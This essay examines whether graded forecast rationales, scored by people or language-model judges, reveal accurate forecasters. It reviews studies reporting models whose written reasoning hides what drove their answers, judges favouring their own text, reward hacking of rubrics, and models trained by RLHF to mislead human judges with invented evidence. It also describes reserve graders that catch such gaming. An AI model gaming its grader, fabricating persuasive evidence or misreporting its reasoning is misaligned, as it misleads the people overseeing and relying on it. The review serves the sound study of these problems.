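In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on problems in mathematics, science and common sense rather than on forecasts. Each model attempted each problem sixteen times, and they estimated its confidence in each attempt from the probabilities it gave to its own words. GPT-4o-mini, which also had the correct answer, then graded the reasoning in a sample of the most confident tenth of attempts for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual grounding.

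Two models that both solved 63.6% of a set of mathematics problems had reasoning scores 16.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. Phi-4-Reasoning was right in 79% of its most confident attempts, slightly more often than a model whose reasoning score was 19 points higher. This suggests that reasoning grades can measure something other than accuracy even when the judge has the answer, which makes them less useful for predicting accuracy.

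The human check in this study is more useful than Prophet Arena's because Pathak and colleagues report a rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones (.73 over 500 samples), which a judge that always gave the same score couldn't achieve. Its headline figure looks worse, with only 78% of the judge's scores within one point of the human ones. When they compared their judge with a model trained to grade solutions step by step, the two hardly agreed across all attempts (.15) and agreed well only on the most confident ones (.78). A rubric score may therefore depend a good deal on the kind of automated grader used.

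Neither design can show how well a judge would grade the rationale for a forecast about 2050, because the judge couldn't use the answer to look for the step that went wrong. It would have to decide without the answer whether an unusual step is a mistake or an insight.

### Does the rationale report what produced the number?

A rationale may not describe how the forecaster reached its forecast, so even a perfect assessment of the text may not measure the reasoning behind the number. People sometimes settle on a number first and find reasons afterward, and language models can do something similar. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%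 of the time. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

Prophet Arena's prompts contain an obvious hint of this kind, the current market price. For a football match between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal in June 2025, the market put the chance of a draw at about 15%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received this price and the same ten news sources. GPT-4o raised the chance of a draw to 20%, citing Madrid's unsettled line-up and new coach. Gemini mentioned the same problems but lowered it to 13%, giving more weight to Madrid's superior quality and an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. Both rationales sound reasonable, but a reader can't tell from either whether the line-up news affected the forecast or the model started from the price and adjusted it slightly.

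A researcher can test GPT-4o's stated reason by removing the line-up news and asking again. If the forecast is still 20%, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. Replacing the market price with a false one would show how closely the forecast follows the market, and whether the rationale mentions that influence.

Prophet Arena provides a small piece of evidence from its test of the longer prompt, which had models set out their reasoning more fully but didn't significantly change their accuracy. Yang and colleagues suspect that the prompt mostly produced a structured summary. If so, the fuller text describes a forecast the model would have made anyway.

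A rubric criterion for faithfulness doesn't solve this problem. Pathak and colleagues define faithfulness as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, but a judge with only the text can't detect a shortcut that the text leaves out. It can check whether the reasons fit together, which is much the same as coherence. In their study, GPT-4o-mini's grades for faithfulness correlated at .90 or more with its grades for coherence and usefulness. Prophet Arena's criterion for mapping has a similar weakness, because a model can arrive at 76% first and then choose weights that produce it, and the arithmetic will still be correct.

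Ahamed and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a separate agent make the forecast from the explanation and the past data, so the text does influence the number. Given the reference explanations, models beat the simple rule 57% of the time on average, compared with 40% without them. But the researchers had selected those explanations because they led to accurate forecasts, so the gain doesn't show how much an explanation written without knowing the outcome would help.

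An unfaithful rationale can still be a useful proxy. If models that write careful rationales also tend to make careful forecasts, the grade will predict accuracy even when the stated reasons are not the real ones. The grade may stop predicting accuracy, however, when the information a model actually relies on is unavailable. A model that follows the market price while citing government statistics will do well on Prophet Arena, but the same style of rationale may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a question that has no market.

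### Good and bad forecasts from the same model

An organiser who has already chosen a model needs grades that identify which of its forecasts to trust, not grades that rank GPT-5 above Llama 4 Scout. A high correlation between grades and accuracy across models is almost no evidence that grades can pick out one model's better forecasts.

GPT-5 at its high setting and Llama 4 Scout, the best and worst of the eleven forecasters in Prophet Arena, differ by 0.035 in average Brier score. The published margins of error imply that a model's scores on individual events typically vary by about 0.13. A grader that recognised which of the two models had written a rationale, without judging the reasoning, would therefore achieve a correlation of about .13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. This isn't far below the .16 that the marker score achieved with people in Team Dynamics. Researchers who pool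 rationales from several models could easily mistake this recognition for an ability to judge reasoning.

Evidence from within a single system is thin and contradictory. In the Polymarket runs that Chai and colleagues checked by hand, flawed reasoning led to the right answer about as often as sound reasoning did. Ahamed and colleagues found the opposite when they had three experts rate 20 explanations from their pipeline. Explanations the filter had kept averaged 3.88 for identifying trends and cycles, compared with 2.72 for those it had discarded. The difference was much smaller for consistency between text and numbers (4.07 against 3.78). The experts didn't have the forecast errors, but it is unclear from the description of the test whether they saw the actual values, as the machine judge did.

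In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 50 summaries whose forecasts had beaten the simple rule and 50 whose forecasts hadn't. The successful ones averaged 4.36 and the failures 1.62, with hardly any overlap. This result is almost certainly too good for Claude to have had only the text to go on. The researchers call the test blind but don't specify what information Claude had, and their pipeline's checking agent had received the forecast errors. If Claude did have only the text, this would be by far the best evidence that a grader can recognise accurate forecasts in advance.

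Prophet Arena could provide a much better test because it stores a rationale with every forecast. Researchers could have a judge grade one model's rationales without seeing the outcomes, then compare the grades with how far each forecast beat or fell short of the market. The comparison with the market matters because some questions are nearly settled when the model answers them. It is easy to forecast those correctly and and to write good rationales for them, so grades would correlate with raw accuracy even if the judge could not recognize good reasoning. The researchers should also repeat the grading with the probabilities hidden.

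It would take about 160 independent questions for a correlation of .16 to reach twice its standard error, and about 400 for a correlation of .10, so the 1,367 events already resolved in 2025 would be more than enough. But 76% of them are sports events, so the result would mostly apply to rationales based on injuries, recent form and betting odds.

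## Do graders favour fluent machine prose?

An organiser who collects forecasts from both people and language models will probably want to grade all the rationales together. Graders might then favour the machine-written rationales even when the forecasts are equally accurate. If the models forecast better, their rationales should get higher grades, so the bias is only the difference in grades that remains when accuracy is equal.

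This bias could do a lot of damage while barely affecting the correlations that researchers usually report. Suppose that half the forecasters are people and half are models, that both groups are equally accurate, and that grades correlate with accuracy at .5 within each group. If graders then give every model a bonus of one standard deviation, the correlation across the whole field falls only to

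.5 / √(1 + ¼) ≈ .45

But if grades follow a bell curve within each group, models will make up about 87% of the top tenth. An organiser who picks forecasters from the top of the list will get a panel made up mostly of models and might conclude that people are worse at forecasting.

### A test with matched forecasts

To measure the bias, a researcher could pair a person's forecast with a model's forecast of the same probability on the same question. If both give 12%, they will have the same Brier score whatever happens. Graders would then grade both rationales without knowing who wrote which. If machine rationales get higher grades on average, the accuracy of these forecasts can't be the reason. About 200 independent pairs would be enough for a gap of 0.2 standard deviations to reach twice its standard error, and the researcher wouldn't have to wait for the questions to resolve.

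Comparing rationales that give the same probability doesn't show whether the grades are fair to forecasters, because whoever wrote the better explanation for 12% may forecast better on other questions. To test fairness, the researcher would compare the average grades of people and models with equally good records on resolved questions.

Karvetski and colleagues graded only rationales written by people, and Yang and colleagues graded only rationales written by machines, so neither study shows how graders treat the two side by side. An experiment could test this by having people answer the same questions as the machines in Prophet Arena, with the same news, and grading their rationales alongside the stored machine ones. For now, we have to rely on evidence from other tasks, such as summarising news and answering medical questions.

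### Model graders and their own text

Much of the research on model graders concerns *self-preference*, a model's tendency to score its own text, or text like it, above equally good text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. If two models apply the same standard, the rates at which each chooses its own summaries over the other's should add up to 100%. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

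The models favoured their own summaries most strongly over human ones. This result is the closest to the worry about forecasts, but also the hardest to interpret, because the adding-up argument works only if both models and people judge the summaries, and no people did. The human summaries may have been worse.

GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with their accuracy. The effects were weaker when the models rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5, which is closer to how graders score rationales. Llama 2 gave summaries from all sources similar scores, while the two GPT models still showed signs of favouring their own.

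A rubric might prevent this by breaking the grade into specific questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested that idea with criteria a computer can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. They counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met, and divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

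On programming problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio describes a rare error. GPT-5's mistakes might also be harder to spot than other models', but among programs that were similarly hard to judge, its ratio stayed between 7 and 15 for all but the easiest. On simple writing instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

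Forecast rationales probably have more in common with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that often require judgement. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other models did, after allowing for its general strictness. The gap was nearly 11 points for the small model Gemma 3 4B and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy, so a forecasting rubric that awards points for clear writing would be more exposed to it than one that awards points for correct dates.

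The length and order of answers also influence model graders. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early research on model judges found a bias towards longer answers and that the order of the answers affected judgements. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was associated with the length of the text.

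### Does the model's own text deserve the higher grade?

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where every answer could be checked. For each mathematics problem, the largest Qwen 2.5 model compared its own answer with another model's. When only one answer was correct and Qwen preferred its own, its own was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own was the wrong one of the two, Qwen still preferred it 86% of the time.

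These figures are consistent if the model nearly always picks its own answer and that answer is usually right. Such a judge looks excellent on problems it can solve but is of little use on those it gets wrong. Nobody can tell yet which kind of problem a question about 2050 is.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that even the mistaken choices may not show self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, so it might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

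The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models on general questions, from an experiment reproduced from *Beyond the Surface* (2025). In that experiment, three outside models decided which answer was better.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
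| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model looks the most biased in the middle column but is really just guessing. The largest chooses its own inferior answer least often, yet about half of those choices seem to come from self-preference. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that roughly half of the earlier results lost statistical significance after this correction. (Their headline figure of 89.6% is harder to use, because the abstract and the introduction define it differently.)

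Roytburg and colleagues' correction can't rule out a general preference for machine prose, because both texts in their comparison come from models and any advantage they share cancels out. A judge that can't answer the question may grade on fluency or confident structure instead, which would favour any model's text over a person's. An organiser comparing people with machines would still face this possible bias.

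### How people judge machine writing

The best evidence on human readers concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy question in writing with either a language model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

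The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to about human message length and writing speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also rated its arguments about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than the unrestricted model's. They may have been responding to substance as well as length, since the limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

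Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (*r* = .05). This is a concern for ratings like those in Team Dynamics, where readers scored how much a rationale helped them update, because a model could earn high ratings by supplying more claims than readers can check.

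Still, policy attitudes have no correct answer, and a conversation lets the persuader respond to objections, which a written rationale doesn't allow. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading wouldn't help a forecaster who had already lost a place on a panel, because organisers record grades straight away.

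Machine text can also beat expert writing in blind comparisons of literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes tests in which readers chose the better written of two excerpts, one by a person and one by a model. But those readers were asked to judge writing quality, which a grader of forecasts is supposed to ignore.

Experts with enough time may be able to judge reasoning separately from fluency. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 business experts grade anonymous answers to 413 questions about management decisions in Europe. The experts took around five hours to assess six models' answers to one question. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five attributes, checked it against a list of requirements for that question, and ranked the answers. Models generally did worst on reasoning and better on communication, although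 GPT-5.5 got relatively poor marks for communication, probably because its answers were so long.

For 33 of the questions, the graders also received an expert's answer mixed in with the models'.

| | Human expert | Best model (Anthropic's Fable 5) | Weakest model (Mistral Large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 | 3.05 |
| Requirements met | 94.9% | 54.8% | 36.9% |
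| Ranked first | 74.2% | 9.1% | 1.5% |

The graders clearly preferred the experts' answers, so machine prose alone can't have determined their grades. They also didn't reward length as the forecasting tournament's raters did, since length correlated at only .09 with an answer's rubric score. But on the general rubric, the best model scored almost as well as the expert, even though it met little more than half of the requirements. An organiser who used only such a rubric could miss most of the difference between the two.

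Some of that difference comes from how Arnal and colleagues, who work for an AI company, built the test. Question authors had to keep rewriting until a language model met no more than 60% of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. They then wrote the expert answers, so they knew what the checklist contained. The researchers don't report the experts' separate scores for reasoning and communication on these 33 questions, so the models may have communicated better but done worse on content.

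The study also included a model grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored the strongest models higher on the rubric than human graders did, and the weakest models lower. The published comparison does not include the expert answers. Adding them would show whether a model grader ranks machine prose above expert writing that human experts prefer.

### Adjusting for length

The simplest correction is to estimate how much grades rise with length and subtract that amount. This would have helped slightly when using the tournament's human ratings to judge single forecasts. But length is somewhat related to accuracy across forecasters, so the same adjustment could also remove useful information when judging them.

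If people and models are graded together and models wrote nearly all the long rationales, subtracting the effect of length may also subtract a real difference in quality between the two groups. It would be safer to estimate the effect separately within each group, where length doesn't indicate whether a person or a model wrote the rationale.

Rationales of equal length can also differ in how many claims they make. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was. A model that fits many claims into 60 words could therefore keep its advantage after the adjustment for length.

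A word limit set in advance avoids the statistics, and the restricted model's tie with the debaters suggests that it could help. But the experiment also slowed the model's replies, so we can't attribute the tie to the word limit alone. A tight limit might also force a careful forecaster to leave out the counter-argument or the comparison class.

### Rewriting everything in one style

An organiser could have a language model rewrite every rationale in the same plain style before grading. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested a small version of this with questions about long stories and articles. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. People who compared 500 original and altered answers found them equally good, so the effect was not due to the edits making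 the answers worse.

The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose. With the differences in style gone, the judge apparently relied more on which answer it agreed with.

This is a serious problem for forecasts. If a grader puts the chance of an event at 60%, removing every difference in style might make it favour rationales that argue for something near 60%. The grades would then reflect the grader's own forecast. Hiding the stated probability would only partly solve this.

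Rewriting can also change the reasoning. A model that makes the prose more fluent may drop words such as "however" and "unlikely", which show how the forecaster weighed the evidence. It may also add a connection the forecaster never made. In the North Korea rationale, the forecaster wrote that time was running out. A rewriter could easily turn this into "because such talks take weeks to arrange, a resumption is unlikely", which is better reasoning than the forecaster gave.

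Hiding names is less risky. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were grading. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Organisers should therefore remove labels, but a written rationale will still have a recognisable style.

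### Grading the claims instead of the prose

A grader could receive a list of the claims in each rationale instead of the text. For the North Korea forecast, the list would contain three claims. The grader would check whether each was true and relevant without seeing the forecaster's prose.

*EuroExec* gives some indirect support for grading content this way. Two experts' scores for the same answer correlated at .52 on the question-specific checklist but only .29 on the general rubric. However, someone has to decide in advance what goes on the checklist. For a question about 2050, that person may leave out the consideration that turns out to matter most, and a forecaster who thought of it would get no credit for it.

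Scoring a rationale by its number of true claims would reward volume, where models have the largest advantage. Scoring it by the share of claims that are true avoids this, but a forecaster could then get full marks for a single safe fact. Under either method, the grader couldn't assess the fit between reasons and number, which counts most in the marker score, because a list of three true facts doesn't show why they add up to 2% and not 20%.

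Nor would a list guarantee neutral grading. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on yes-or-no criteria with objectively correct answers.

### Using graders from different model families

If each model favours its own text, combining several should dilute the effect. Suppose that a judge gives all machine-written text a bonus of *m* over human text, and its own text an additional bonus of *d*. Averaging *k* judges, only one of which wrote the text, leaves a total bonus of

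*m* + *d*/*k*

With five judges, a self-preference of 4.6 points falls to about 0.9, but the shared preference for machine text stays exactly where it was.

Pombal and colleagues used the simple writing instructions to test a panel of five models from different families, which decided by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Models from different families may also not be fully independent, since *Who Judges Matters* cites research showing that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves.

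The researchers also reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which the judges disagreed. In forecasting, this could remove the most valuable criteria, because sensible graders can agree that a rationale cites three sources but disagree about whether it weighs them well.

An organiser could instead bar each model from grading its own family's rationales. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but different judges would then grade different rationales, so the organiser would have to adjust for how strict each judge is. The ban would also not reduce *m*. To measure *m* and test whether any of these corrections reduces it, the organiser would still need pairs of equally accurate forecasts, one by a person and one by a machine.

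## What happens when rationales are written to please the grader

Most of the correlations so far come from rationales by forecasters who had little reason to care about the grade. Those forecasting in 2011–2015 couldn't have tailored their rationales to sixty markers that nobody had yet devised. Once an organiser uses grades to choose a panel, pay a bonus or train a model, forecasters have a reason to write differently, and the old correlation may no longer hold. There was a hint of this in the tournament's own experiment, where forecasters judged on their reasoning earned higher ratings without forecasting better.

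### A worked example

Suppose that a rationale's grade is the sum of the quality of its reasoning and its polish, where polish means anything that raises the grade without improving the forecast. If the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, the grade has a variance of 2 and correlates with quality at

1/√2 ≈ .71

An organiser grades 100 rationales and picks the one with the highest grade. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between grade and quality is 0.71, so the winner's quality averages 0.71 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

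Then the forecasters learn what the grader likes. Some add much more polish than others, so the variance of polish rises to 9. The reasoning is as good as before, but the correlation falls to 1/√10 ≈ .32 and the winner's average quality falls to 0.8. The winner's grade still rises, from 3.5 points above average to 7.9, so an organiser who looks only at the top grades will think forecasters have improved.

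Polishing rationales to please the grader distorts the ranking when some authors do it more than others. If everyone added the same amount of polish, the ranking wouldn't change. The distortion may therefore be worst when some authors have learned what the grader likes and others haven't.

Even then, a higher grade in this example always predicts better reasoning. An extra point on the grade predicts half a point more quality before the change and a tenth of a point more afterwards. Choosing the highest-graded of 10,000 rationales would still be better than choosing the highest-graded of 100, but that isn't always true with real graders.

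### When a higher score means lower quality

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimised too far against such a model's score. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold standard" of quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, optimised answers against those, and checked the results with the large model.

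They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite, much as an organiser picks the best-graded rationale. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes in response to the scores. For best-of-*n*, the gain in true quality followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

The variable *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary output. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *α* sets how quickly quality rises at first, and *β* sets how quickly the grader's mistakes reduce that gain. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, the best of 150 gains 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. The small reward model's own score rises throughout.

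Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at values up to 60,000.

They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the grader learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the optimised answers will keep getting longer after the extra length has stopped helping. Similarly, the tournament's better forecasters tended to write longer rationales, but nearly all the rationales were short, so this pattern is no reason to prefer a 2,000-word rationale.

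Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimization, and more training data generally helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so an organiser can't use their results to work out how many resolved forecasts a grader needs.

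*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. An organiser who adjusts grades for length may therefore still face over-optimization once authors start aiming at the adjusted grade.

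Gao and colleagues used a language model as the gold standard in their experiments, so the curves don't show what people would have thought of the answers. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people as graders. They trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for that choice. For the first version, the reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments. For the second, it imitated the preferences of users on a public website for comparing chatbots. A third model wrote computer programs and earned its reward when they passed two simple tests.

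The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computing or electronics ten minutes to judge each program. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
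| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the second row, readers did worse than a coin toss, although they spent as much time on each answer as before.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss because they contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence more convincing, even when the model had made it up. This is worrying for forecasting because the marker score is higher when the reasons fit the number, and human raters favour factual content. Both qualities may stop indicating good forecasters once forecasters try to produce them for the grade.

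When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem wasn't training itself.

The models were small and the judges were hurried, and experts with more time might do better. But these judges had a big advantage over anyone grading a forecast about 2050, because the passage in front of them contained the answer. The tournament participant quoted at the start proposed giving each judge of a rationale the same ten minutes.

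*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a similar problem with political arguments. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The later experiments with debaters suggest one reason, which is that rewarding a model for persuasion does not reward it for checking its claims if false claims persuade readers about as well as true ones.

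### Rubric scores as a training reward

A rubric should be harder to satisfy with polish alone, because it states what the grader is looking for. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested this by training a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and a judge model decided which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, which played no part in the training, graded the same answers on the same criteria.

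Before training, GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. During training, the researchers counted how often the whole panel rejected credit that the model being trained had just begun to earn. That share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. The judge's agreement with the panel on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to its reliability on answers optimized for its score.

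With a much stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and the share didn't grow. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as giving full credit for a criterion that an answer only partly met, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

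*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more extreme case in medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the rubric's items by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. When two judges compared the models without the rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

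Forecasting rubrics also tend to check whether a rationale includes items such as a base rate, a source or a counter-argument. Extra material does less harm in a rationale than in medical advice, since an irrelevant counter-argument doesn't have to change the probability. But the extra material can still make the grade less informative.

A rising total score can also hide a fall in one of its parts. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score systematically fell as the total rose, and that models favoured the qualities that more criteria covered. If a rubric had six criteria on evidence and one on the size of the probability, a forecaster could gain more on evidence than they lost on the probability. To prevent such trade-offs, the researchers compared answers with each other on each quality separately before combining the results.

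### A forecaster trained on a rubric

The experiment closest to the proposal has a more encouraging result. Chai and colleagues trained a forecasting model on rubric grades, without using outcomes, and then scored its forecasts on questions that resolved within weeks. A judge model graded the forecaster's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. If the judge found a serious violation, such as an invented fact, the reward was −1 however good the rest of the work was.

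The researchers compared an ordinary set-up, in which the model received one grade for a whole attempt, with one in which it regularly summarised its findings in notes and received a grade for each stage. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Measure | Before rubric training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score on ForecastBench, ordinary set-up | .198 | .197 | .179 |
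| Brier score on ForecastBench, with notes | .192 | .151 | .176 |
| Brier score behind the Polymarket price, ordinary set-up | .087 | .104 | .028 |
| Brier score behind the Polymarket price, with notes | .028 | .012 | .026 |

In three of the four cases, forecasts improved on both benchmarks. In the fourth, they got worse on one and hardly changed on the other. The largest gain, from .192 to .151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, is hard to explain by chance unless many of the questions depended on the same events. The smaller differences on Polymarket, with only 126 questions, could easily be due to chance. On a third benchmark, FutureX, the model with the best Brier scores did no better after the rubric training than before it.

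So models can aim at a reasoning grade and become better forecasters. Several features of this experiment may have helped. The judge had the results of the forecaster's searches and could check claims against them. Its instructions also told it not to reward length, self-praise or the rubric's own vocabulary. (The trained models still wrote 14% and 24% more.)

Training was also short. Chai and colleagues used each of 680 questions once, five at a time, for a total of 136 updates. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak judge, scores on an independent test rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. The two kinds of training aren't directly comparable, but Chai and colleagues may have stopped before scores peaked.

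Some of the improvement may not carry over to distant questions. One criterion gives credit for basing the probability on a base rate, a market price or a breakdown into scenarios. In both cases the researchers describe in detail, the forecaster found a market price and used it. A model that learns to look up market prices will earn better grades and make better forecasts, but most questions about 2050 have no market price.

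### Training on outcomes

Developers can avoid these problems on short questions by rewarding accuracy directly. However persuasive a rationale is, it can't change whether the event happens.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 resolved Polymarket events, using the Brier score as the reward. The model's accuracy improved substantially, but it didn't learn to search because the researchers had collected its information in advance.

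*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. In *OpenForecaster*, their summary of the work, the researchers say the model was competitive with models more than ten times its size on 302 later questions. To make grading possible, they allowed only answers of up to three words that an article stated outright. They left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

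Chai and colleagues avoided grading on outcomes because outcomes take time to arrive and reward lucky guesses. The AI company UniPat also grades its forecasting model's reasoning without waiting for outcomes. *FutureWorld* objects that this puts an extra step between the reward and what matters.

Luck is as likely to help one style of reasoning as another, so its effect averages out over thousands of questions. A grader's consistent mistakes persist however many questions it grades, and a model can learn to exploit them.

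Chai and colleagues give a condition for when an imperfect rubric is a better training signal than outcomes. Let *σ*ₒ be the noise in the signal from outcomes, *σ*ᵣ the smaller noise from a perfect rubric, and *b* a limit on the error that the real rubric introduces. The rubric has the advantage whenever

*b* < *σ*ₒ − *σ*ᵣ

Their proof assumes a fixed model, but *b* can grow as the model learns what the rubric gets wrong, as apparently happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge. A rubric could therefore be the better signal early in training but the worse one later. *b* is also hard to estimate without outcomes to compare with the grades.

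Developers can also combine the two. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) rewards a forecaster as events resolve and uses the forecaster's failures to write harder questions about its weaknesses. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), a model answering questions about long documents earns a reward for good reasoning only when its answer is correct, so it can't earn that reward by listing plausible names from the documents. An organiser could similarly pay a bonus for good reasoning only when a forecast beats the crowd. Luck would decide some of the bonuses, and the organiser couldn't pay any on distant questions until they resolved.

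### Keeping a grader in reserve

An organiser can detect trouble by keeping a second grader whose scores never affect anyone's reward. The experiments on rubric training support this approach, since independent judges revealed that quality was falling while the official score rose. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades the model's answers every 20 training steps. The paper tracks both the gap between the two scores and the share of credited criteria that the stronger judge rejects.

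The reserve grader should differ from the official one as much as possible. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than the other judges did. At least one reserve grader should also work without the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel couldn't detect what the rubric left out while grading by it.

Still, all graders may share a weakness. Wen and colleagues' models never received scores from the people who later judged them, but still misled those people. A gap between the official and reserve grades is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement doesn't rule one out. The reserve grader also stops being independent if the organiser starts using its scores to choose forecasters.

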